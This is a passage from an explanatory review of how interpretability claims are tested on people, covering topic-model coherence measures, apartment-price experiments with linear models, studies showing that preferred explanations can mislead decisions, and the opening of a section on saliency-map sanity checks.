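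CTM generally predicted best. It had the highest likelihood in three of the six combinations of collection and number of topics, and in five of the six it gave the words that actually appeared a higher rank than the other models did. With human judges, it generally did worst on both tests, while LDA was usually best at word intrusion. Across the fitted models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower precision. Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics help a model predict but are harder for people to use.

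The test may have been biased against CTM. Because its topics correlate, the intruder for one topic could come from a closely related one, and a theatre word, for example, is hard to spot among film words. The experiment is therefore better evidence that likelihood can't be used to measure readability than that better prediction makes topics less readable.

Even so, it changed what a claim of interpretability could mean for these models, because a topic's face validity could now be scored. A model could score badly even if its developers had picked attractive examples to print. Chang and colleagues also concluded that their work validated topics as a way to explore collections and find documents. That goes beyond the evidence, because nobody in the experiment explored a collection or looked for a document. Spotting "apple" among the animals doesn't show that the animal topic would help with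 any research question. The paper itself advised developers to evaluate models on real tasks.

### Replacing the judges with a formula

Most developers followed a different suggestion from the same paper, which was to write a program that simulates the human judges. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) asked nine people to rate 237 topics from news articles and books on a three-point scale, then looked for a formula that gave similar ratings. The most consistent formula counted how often pairs of a topic's words appeared within ten words of each other in Wikipedia. On the news topics, its scores correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings, almost the same as the 0.79 correlation between one person's ratings and those of the rest.

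Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, adopted a refined version called normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which became the standard measure of topic coherence:

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

Suppose two words each appear in one of every 1,000 stretches of text. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in one of every million. If they appear together in one of every 10,000, that is 100 times as often as expected by chance, and their NPMI is $\log_{10} 100 / \log_{10} 10{,}000 = 2/4 = 0.5$. Unrelated words score 0, and words that only ever appear together score 1. A topic's coherence combines the scores of all the pairs among its top words.

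Lau and colleagues checked NPMI on the topics from the 2009 experiment. NPMI averaged over all of a model's topics had correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 with human ratings, though each correlation was calculated from only nine fitted models. For single topics, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.74.

They also found that human ratings and human word-intrusion results agreed only moderately on individual topics. Everyone found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", presumably "unionist", yet people rated the topic as barely coherent. An intruder can be easy to spot because it is so unlike the other words, even when those words have little in common with each other.

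Once developers had a formula, they largely stopped asking people to judge topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested this systematically with people. Researchers had validated NPMI only on older models. Newer models often learn from word representations closely related to counts of which words occur together, so they might raise the score without making topics clearer to a reader.

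Hoyle and colleagues therefore ran the human tests again, on a standard version of LDA and two neural models. They calculated that detecting differences reliably takes at least 15 people per topic, so the eight in the 2009 experiment were too few. One of the neural models, D-VAE, had clearly the highest NPMI. People found D-VAE's intruders more often but gave higher ratings to LDA, and all the differences were smaller than the NPMI scores implied. NPMI's correlation with human results ranged from 0.28 to 0.48 for ratings and from 0.17 to 0.43 for intrusion, depending on which texts supplied the word counts.

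Automatic coherence still tracks human judgement, but too loosely to decide which model is better. Hoyle and colleagues drew pairs of random sets of topics, treated each set as a model, and compared the models in each pair using both people's scores and automatic formulas. Even with the best formula, about a fifth of the significant differences weren't supported by people's scores. For some versions of NPMI, it was nearly half.

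Some of the topics on which NPMI and people disagreed most show why:

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |

NPMI gives high scores to specialized words that always appear together, such as the abbreviations in company earnings reports. People recognized the words in D-VAE's topics only about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. D-VAE's scores rose when the researchers dropped answers from people who didn't know the words, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

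The bedroom topic is a problem for the human test as well. Its words come from the newspaper's property listings, so the topic matches a real and distinct kind of article. Most workers missed the intruder because "taxes" and "bedroom" don't look related to someone who isn't thinking of property listings. Word intrusion measures whether the words in a list seem related to someone who doesn't know the archive, and a researcher who does know it may judge the list differently.

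### Language models as judges

Large language models offered another way to replace human judges, and researchers have since used them similarly on the features inside neural networks. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the topics and tasks from the 2021 experiment. It found 72.2% of the intruders, compared with 71.2% for people. But it succeeded on different topics than people did, and its topic-by-topic correlation with them was only 0.36, compared with 0.40 for NPMI at its best. Its ratings of topics matched people's much more closely, with a correlation of 0.59 against NPMI's 0.44.

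Stammbach and colleagues also found that the coherence of a model's word lists did not indicate how well it had grouped the documents, as judged by categories that people had already assigned. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, had objected that automatic measures imitate human tests that differ from how people use topic models. One response is to use the documents in the scoring. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares the words a topic model considers most typical of a document with keywords that a language model chooses after reading it.

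*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) used a test closer to real use. Researchers who analyse texts by hand typically work out a category from some documents and then apply it to others, so participants did the same. Each person read a topic's keywords and seven of its documents, wrote a label, and judged how well seven more documents fitted that label. A good topic model should agree with those judgements. NPMI had essentially no correlation with topics' performance on this test. A version of LDA about 20 years old did at least as well as two newer methods.

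Given the same task, the best language models judged single documents about as well as a randomly chosen person. Both models and people were less reliable at ranking whole topics. On summaries of US legislation, the rankings based on one person's fit judgements had a correlation of only 0.09 with those based on everyone else's, so there was little human agreement for a model to match. The paper describes its test as application-grounded, but the participants were online workers with no research question of their own, so the test is human-grounded by Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. According to the paper, disagreement between several people is also a strong sign of a bad topic, and a language model that replaces one person can't reveal that disagreement.

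Formulas and people can disagree even when the people are experts. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and recruited philosophy students who knew the field. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence but the lowest success at word intrusion (69.3%), while BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest success (90.0%). Unfamiliar words probably can't explain this reversal, as they partly could in 2021. Some models got easier intruders than others, but correcting for that didn't change the ranking. The margins of error were wide, so the exact order of the models is uncertain.

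For topics that change over time, *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) reports that agreement between coherence scores and human judgement ranges from strongly positive to negative, depending on the model and the collection. Developers still use the old measures. *Similar but Not Redundant* (November 2026) reports NPMI because it remains common, but acknowledges that it matches human judgement poorly. It also uses a language model to rate coherence and take the word intrusion test. The evidence from 2023 supports using a language model for the ratings much more strongly than for the intrusion test.

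## Simple linear models: does a readable model help its users?

A topic model's word lists may turn out to be nonsense, so researchers have an obvious reason to test them on people. They usually don't test linear models this way, since many think a weighted sum is interpretable by nature. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) classes linear models as interpretable "by their very design", because a feature's weight, or coefficient, shows a reader how much the feature contributes. It adds that the features must also mean something to the reader.

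People who can read a model may not make better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they do in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people. The researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting data, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

### One model shown in four ways

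Participants used a model to help them predict the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model used either two of these facts (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight. Participants saw either the model's coefficients (a clear model) or only its predictions (a black box). This made four groups, and some experiments added a fifth that worked without a model.

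Comparisons like this often can't show whether people reacted to the simpler model's simplicity or to its predictions, because its predictions also differ. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, and by picking ordinary apartments for which the two predictions agreed when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference between the groups on those apartments had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

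The two-feature model computed a price in dollars like this:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

To exploit the large coefficient for bathrooms, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model valued it at $3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$ dollars, which participants saw as 1.5 million. A buyer would notice that three bathrooms leave little room for anything else, but the formula can't account for that.

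For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the participant's guess at it and $u_a$ the participant's own price, then

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m| \qquad\qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

Suppose someone expects the model to value the three-bathroom apartment at 1.3 million dollars, sees that it predicts 1.5 million, and settles on 1.4 million as their own estimate. The simulation error is 200,000 dollars and the deviation is 100,000. A small deviation was a good sign on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants, but a large one was better on the three-bathroom apartment because it meant that the participant had corrected the model.

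Deviation can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the model all along. One of the later experiments therefore also used weight of advice, which compares a person's price before seeing the prediction ($u_1$) with their price afterwards ($u_2$):

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who estimates 1.1 million, sees the model's prediction of 1.5 million, and revises to 1.4 million has a weight of advice of $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. Ignoring the model gives 0 and adopting its prediction gives 1.

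### Easier to predict, harder to correct

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They practised on ten apartments whose real prices they learned, and then priced twelve more. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, in thousands of dollars, from the version of the paper published in 2021:

| Presentation | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in the person's own price |
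|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Clear, eight features | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Black box, two features | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Black box, eight features | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | | | 331 |

People predicted the outputs of the clear two-feature model much better than those of any other model. But with eight features, people who saw all the coefficients made the largest simulation errors of any group, larger than those of people who saw none. This is a problem for the idea that linear models are interpretable by nature, since both clear models were linear and showed all their coefficients.

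Although participants could predict what the clear two-feature model would do, they did not follow it significantly more closely than the eight-feature black box. The researchers had expected that they would. Having a model reduced participants' errors by 80,000 to 100,000 dollars, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw a black box. The researchers had expected the opposite, though they had not registered a prediction about the direction of the effect. The apartment was invented and has no real price, so calling the price inflated is their judgement, though a fairly safe one.

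The results for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms support the same conclusion. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.10 million, so this was the exception where the groups saw different predictions. People who saw coefficients priced the apartment less accurately than people who saw a black box, and people with no model were more accurate than both.

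Participants rated their confidence in the predictions slightly higher for the clear two-feature model than for the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, yet they followed the two models equally closely. A researcher who had only collected ratings might have reported that showing coefficients increases trust.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The main results were the same, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant. Together, the experiments are weak evidence that people's stated confidence generally doesn't match their behaviour, but a good reason not to use one as a substitute for the other.

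### Why coefficients might hide a mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before hearing of any model. They then saw a prediction for each apartment and gave a final price. This time the coefficients did no detectable harm, and people who saw them corrected the three-bathroom price about as well as people who didn't.

The weight-of-advice results don't support the idea that people follow a clear two-feature model more closely than an eight-feature black box. But the two models differ both in the number of features and in whether people can see the coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separate these effects in an appendix and find that showing the coefficients made a significant difference. They don't state its direction, but the figures and the planned comparison together imply that people gave clear models more weight. In the first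 experiment the difference went the other way, with people deviating about 12,000 dollars more from clear models than from black boxes. The safest conclusion is that showing the coefficients has no consistent effect on how closely people follow a model.

The researchers suggested two possible reasons why the harm disappeared. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they chose their own price. People with the clear two-feature model guessed well, so they saw a high number for the three-bathroom apartment. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, people saw their own earlier price instead. The other possible reason was information overload. The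 coefficients may have taken up so much attention that people overlooked how strange the apartment was, and pricing the apartments first would have made them look at each one more carefully.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average if they saw the coefficients and $1.32 million if they didn't. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The researchers also tried an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and again the valuations of the two groups differed significantly only without the warning.

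The harm recurred when nobody had to guess, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results better, and other researchers have suspected it too. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 70-person study in which people with more relevant information took longer but did no better. But nobody recorded what the apartment participants looked at or thought about, and they may have found 1.5 million more reasonable once they saw the calculation behind it. The warning also asked them to take the unusual layout into account, which is close to telling them to depart from the model, and it lowered the price in the black-box group as well.

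The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model, flagging unusual cases, and hiding coefficients until someone asks for them. Flagging unusual cases is the only one of these they tested by random assignment. The apparent benefit of estimating first comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

### Interpretability as a latent property

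Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the experiments around the view that interpretability is a latent property, meaning that nobody can adjust or measure it directly. Designers can change factors that may influence it, such as the number of features, whether the coefficients are visible, or the screen layout. Researchers can measure outcomes that it may affect, such as how well people predict the model's output, follow it when it is right, and correct it when it is wrong. On this view, designers can't settle by intuition whether a model is interpretable, because that depends on how people behave when they use it.

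Two of the researchers, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, argue in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that anyone who claims a model is intelligible should state a testable hypothesis about particular people and their goals, and then test it. Their advice is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim, but it applies even to models that look too simple to need testing.

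Treating interpretability as one latent property raises a difficulty. Psychologists infer a trait such as anxiety partly because its signs tend to occur together. In the apartment experiments, showing people the two coefficients made them better at predicting the model but worse at correcting it, so it is unclear whether the model became more or less interpretable. The researchers accept that a factor can affect different outcomes in different ways, so the result doesn't refute their view. But the word "interpretability" then conveys very little, and it would be clearer to say which outcome improved.

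*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) used a computer to search for accurate models, then used tests on people instead of a formula to judge which were interpretable. The results tended to favour different proxies for interpretability on different datasets, so a measure such as the number of features might suit one problem but not another. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) scores participants separately on their predictions, their answers to questions about how the model works, and their ability to spot the ranges in which the model is most wrong.

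### What extra complexity costs

The apartment experiments compared only two sizes of model. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied complexity in smaller steps and estimated how much time each step added. Their paper, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, is the conference version of their study with rules about aliens. It tested if-then rules rather than linear models, but the question of how much a person can work through is the same.

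Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six seconds. Going from two lines to ten added roughly 10 seconds in total, and going from one concept to five added roughly 20. Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out added another 8 to 13 seconds. Repeating terms made no significant difference, although designers often try to reduce overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers would do better to limit length and be careful about introducing concepts.

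The effect of length is less certain than that of concepts. Lage and colleagues write that it was significant only in the food experiment, but the figures they report meet their strict threshold only in the medicine experiment. The two experiments gave similar estimates, so this is probably a slip and doesn't change the overall finding.

The researchers think participants were slower but no less accurate because the instructions told them to put accuracy ahead of speed. The researchers also kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who were already reasonably good at following logical rules. People who struggle with such rules might give wrong answers rather than take longer.

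Participants' ratings of difficulty mostly matched their response times, so researchers might be able to just ask people how hard a model is to use, which would be much cheaper. Lage and colleagues are cautious about that because participants were paid per task and may have disliked slow questions for reducing their hourly earnings.

These experiments were also less demanding than pricing apartments. Participants had all the information they needed for a correct answer on the screen, and they never had to decide whether a rule was wrong. A design that makes rules quicker to apply could still make a bad rule harder to notice, as happened with the bathrooms in the apartment task. Lage and colleagues say that future studies need to connect performance on such exercises to real tasks, including finding errors.

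### How far the results reach

The participants in the apartment experiments were all members of the public, working on one kind of problem in a single short session. The researchers paid them a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, regardless of accuracy. A professional valuer might well notice three bathrooms in a tiny apartment, whatever else was on the screen. The evidence of harm also comes from a handful of apartments that the researchers chose because the model did badly on them. It shows that coefficients can make a mistake harder to catch, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

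The particular models may also have affected the results. People with the two-feature model could see six other facts that it ignored, which might have made them trust it less. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for total rooms because the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who didn't realize this could easily have mistaken the negative coefficient for an error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention both problems and can't rule either out.

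Expertise may not be enough to solve the problem. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a study in which they and others watched data scientists use two popular interpretability tools and then surveyed a larger group. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed. This is only indirect evidence about simple linear models, because the graphs were more complicated than a pair of coefficients.

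In a later experiment, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Their readable model added up separate contributions from temperature, time of day and four other features, and some participants saw a graph of each contribution. The graphs made people only slightly more willing to use the model, and the difference wasn't significant. Letting people adjust the predictions had a clear effect. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the graphs, and it didn't examine unusual cases. Still, it suggests that readable models can fail to attract users even when the task doesn't involve apartments and participants are paid for accuracy.

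There is still a good case for readable models, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach give a well-known example. In the 1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model consisted of readable rules, and the researchers noticed that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. It did so because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received excellent treatment and usually recovered. Without readable rules, the researchers might have missed the error, and a hospital that relied on the model could have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

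Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own model in much the same way. They could see that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they knew what sort of apartment would expose the flaw. The readable coefficients helped them find the model's mistake, but they were studying the model, while the participants were pricing apartments. A policy maker checking that a sentencing model doesn't use race would also be studying the model. None of the four experiments asked participants to study the model.

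## Explanations people prefer and explanations that help them decide

Few studies observe people making decisions with a model, as the apartment-price experiments did. It is easier to ask people how much they like or trust an explanation, or to have them use it to guess the model's output (forward simulation). Either shortcut might be good enough if the explanation that does best on it also does best when people make real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both shortcuts with photographs of meals.

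### Guessing the AI's answer and giving one's own

Participants saw 24 plates of food, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same questions and got 75% of them right. Its answers were explained with either four other meals that it categorized as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. Both kinds of explanation could reveal a mistake. For one plate, the list included avocados and bacon, but the photograph showed apples and beets. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the similar meals were sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

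In the guessing task, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the deciding task, 102 people answered the questions themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation. Everyone who got explanations saw similar meals for 12 plates and ingredient lists for the other 12.

| | Guessing: similar meals | Guessing: ingredients | Deciding: similar meals | Deciding: ingredients |
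|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI had made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

The preferences reversed between the tasks. After the guessing task, 62% of people said they would rather use the version with similar meals to judge the fat content of food, but most of the people who actually judged the food preferred the other version.

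In the deciding task, people also preferred the type of explanation that was worse at helping them catch mistakes. They overruled a wrong answer 48% of the time with ingredient lists, which is about chance, and 63% of the time with similar meals. These figures are imprecise because each person saw only three mistakes with each type, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with both types.

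Explanations helped overall. People answered 46% of the questions correctly without the AI, 68% when they saw only its answer, and 74% when they also saw an explanation. However, someone who copied the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%.

People correctly predicted 64% of the AI's decisions with either type of explanation, so the guessing scores did not reflect the difference in catching mistakes. The scores are also hard to interpret because the true fat content was on the screen. A participant who ignored the explanations and assumed that the AI was always right would have predicted 75% of its decisions.

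### Why the preferences might have reversed

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ in how much attention people pay to the explanations. The guessing task is about the AI, so people have to study its explanations, and they prefer the type that is easier to work through because people generally avoid mental effort when they can. Participants in that task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. In the deciding task, people can answer without examining the explanation. The researchers suspect that many found the lists too much work and followed the AI, and perhaps also took a demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

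A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people did the deciding task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the guessing task. Speaking may have made them think harder about the explanations. But they were mostly graduate students, so they may have differed from the online participants in other ways.

Besides attention, the two tasks differed in the information they gave participants. Only the guessing task gave the true fat content, and only the deciding task's explanations mentioned the AI's recommendation. Nobody measured what participants looked at in either task. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) did track people's eyes. Participants looked at the explanations but spent less time looking at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking. They liked having explanations, but the explanations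 made no significant difference to how much of the AI's advice they accepted or how confident they were. An explanation can evidently hold people's attention without making them check the AI's advice more carefully.

Buçinca and colleagues consider the deciding task application-grounded because the system is meant for ordinary people judging food. This uses Doshi-Velez and Kim's term loosely, since the AI was simulated and nobody was choosing a meal. The experiment therefore compares a simplified task with a more realistic one, and both could differ from everyday use more than they differ from each other.

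### Explanations tuned to persuade

If people's approval is a poor guide to how well an explanation works, optimizing for approval could do harm. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Persuasive explanations include harmless changes such as shortening a decision tree. But tests on people can favour explanations that match their expectations, as Nauta and colleagues' review noted. Herman thinks this bias could build up as researchers publish the methods that score best and others copy them, so that the field could drift towards telling people what they already believe.

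Herman suggests building the most accurate explanation first and adapting it to people in a separate step. For example, a researcher could fit a tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10, which would show how much accuracy the simplification cost. Another suggestion is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the computer minimizes when it builds the explanation:

$$C_{\text{user}} \sum_i \left(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\right)^2$$

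Here $y_{\text{user}}(x_i)$ is what the user expects for case $x_i$, $\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)$ is what the explanation predicts, and $C_{\text{user}}$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. If a user expects a risk of 0.8 and the explanation predicts 0.5, that case adds $0.09 \times C_{\text{user}}$ to the penalty. The designer can then control how far the explanation is adjusted towards the user's expectations. Herman admits that collecting these expectations takes a lot of resources and that any trait left out of the formula would still bias the results unnoticed. Herman argues for the approach but does not test it in an experiment.

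Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how far such persuasion can go. They asked 47 law students which facts a program should use when advising judges on bail. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail time and earlier failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. It was a set of if-then rules, so people could read exactly what it did.

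Next, they generated three other sets of rules as explanations of this classifier. Each had a fidelity of 97% to 99%, meaning it gave the same output as the classifier in that share of test cases. As Rudin had warned, correlated facts can stand in for race and gender, so even an explanation that always gives the same output as a classifier may rely on different facts.

Forty-one of the students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the rules said yes, as did 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. When the explanation left out all four facts, 70% said yes. When it included the two facts they wanted but left out race and gender, 88% said yes. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations.

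There were only about ten students in each group, but the differences are too large to put down to chance. The students checked for the right thing, but the explanation misled them. Herman's first suggestion would have offered little protection, because the most misleading explanation had a fidelity of 98.2%, compared with 98.9% for the one that revealed race and gender. Letting people ask questions seemed to help. Six other students could request explanations of how the classifier treated particular groups, such as defendants of different races, and only one trusted the classifier.

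Persuasive wording alone seems to have less effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. A language model supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw predictions alone, but extremely persuasive ones didn't increase this further. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any group, apparently because people with explanations also followed more of the wrong predictions.

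### Ratings and decisions measured together

Several recent studies collected ratings and measured performance in the same experiment. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 Americans practise choosing the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. A third got a useful explanation after each practice case, a third got one with no new information, and the rest got none. All then took a test without help. People rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying, but on the test, those who had received useful ones made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones, who did no better than those who had received none.

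In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge whether a language model's answers to science and maths problems were right. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam and were chosen to be too hard for the participants to solve. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
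|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 83.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 72.4% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning text | 64.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The full reasoning text | 56.5% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

The explanation that people most often rated helpful also led them to accept the most wrong answers, although each figure for wrong answers comes from only about a hundred judgements, so chance could account for much of the difference. People were asked whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, yet the one they most often rated helpful was an argument that a different model had written afterwards.

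*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap when preferences are the training target. People had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short text, with hints such as "look for informal language". The researchers trained one model to write hints that people preferred and another to write hints that led people to the right answer. People chose the first model's hints over those of untrained models 62.2% of the time. But readers using them were right only 54.0% of the time, compared with 50.2% with no hints and 63.8% with the second model's hints.

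The preference data suggest why. When people chose between two hints about an AI-written text, one suggesting an AI author and the other a human one, they picked the hint that pointed to the right answer only 50.8% of the time. They had a stronger preference for length, choosing the longer hint 58.7% of the time when it was over 50 words longer.

The second model's success doesn't make its hints good explanations. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of its hints pointed to signs of an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other method, so they came close to giving away the answer. They resemble the highlights Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which help users without showing what the model relied on. A model trained only to detect AI writing was right 85.6% of the time by itself. Readers might have done better with a model's verdict than with any hint, but no group in the experiment saw only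 a verdict.

The explanations people rate highest are sometimes also the ones that help them most. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People rated explanations by a language model above those by human experts, and also scored highest with them, at 72.5%, compared with 55.5% with the experts' explanations and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. In an earlier study with visual puzzles, explanations had raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Perhaps ratings are more reliable when people can check an explanation themselves. They can do this with a verbal argument about a short passage, but the participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment mostly couldn't check the explanations they were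 given.

### Checking the cheap test against the real one

Researchers still have good reasons to use simplified tasks. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow the field down, and they call for cheap tests that correctly predict results in real use. Realistic studies can also be badly designed. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) criticizes one that compared doctors using an explained prediction with doctors using only their own knowledge, because any improvement might have come entirely from the prediction. Researchers would have learned more about the explanations from a simplified experiment with the right comparison group.

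Simulated users can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses simulated users to predict which kind of explanation will suit which task. For instance, short explanations should work best when people have to predict a model's output under time pressure. The paper then tests these predictions on real people.

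Shu and colleagues' experiment shows how much the checking matters. They first collected 21,263 decisions from real people and trained a small program to predict, for any text and hint, how likely a reader was to answer correctly. They used its predictions to guide the training of their successful model. They also tried replacing the people with a language model told to act as a participant. It answered 76.4% of the questions correctly, while people with the same hints answered 51.3% correctly, and training on its decisions produced hints that got readers to only 55.2%. Even the program trained on real decisions overestimated how well readers would do with the final hints, predicting that they would be right 71.2% of the time, about seven points more than they achieved.

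## Saliency maps that survive the destruction of the model

For several years, developers of heat maps for images worked without even the kind of user ratings that other explanations received. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts how they kept replacing noisy maps with cleaner-looking ones but never measured whether the cleaner maps were more accurate. The 2017 paper on one such method, SmoothGrad, explains that nobody knew the correct map for a network, so the researchers followed earlier work and compared maps by eye.

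*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test saliency maps without knowing which map is correct. The researchers destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed. With some popular methods, the maps hardly changed. Been Kim, one of the researchers, had written the 2017 paper on "you'll know it when you see it" with Doshi-Velez.

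### How to compute a saliency map

A saliency map gives every pixel a number for its importance to the network's output. Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for one class, such as a bird species, and $x$ the list of pixel values. The simplest map is the gradient:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The gradient at each pixel is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation calculates the gradient for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the network from the score to the image.

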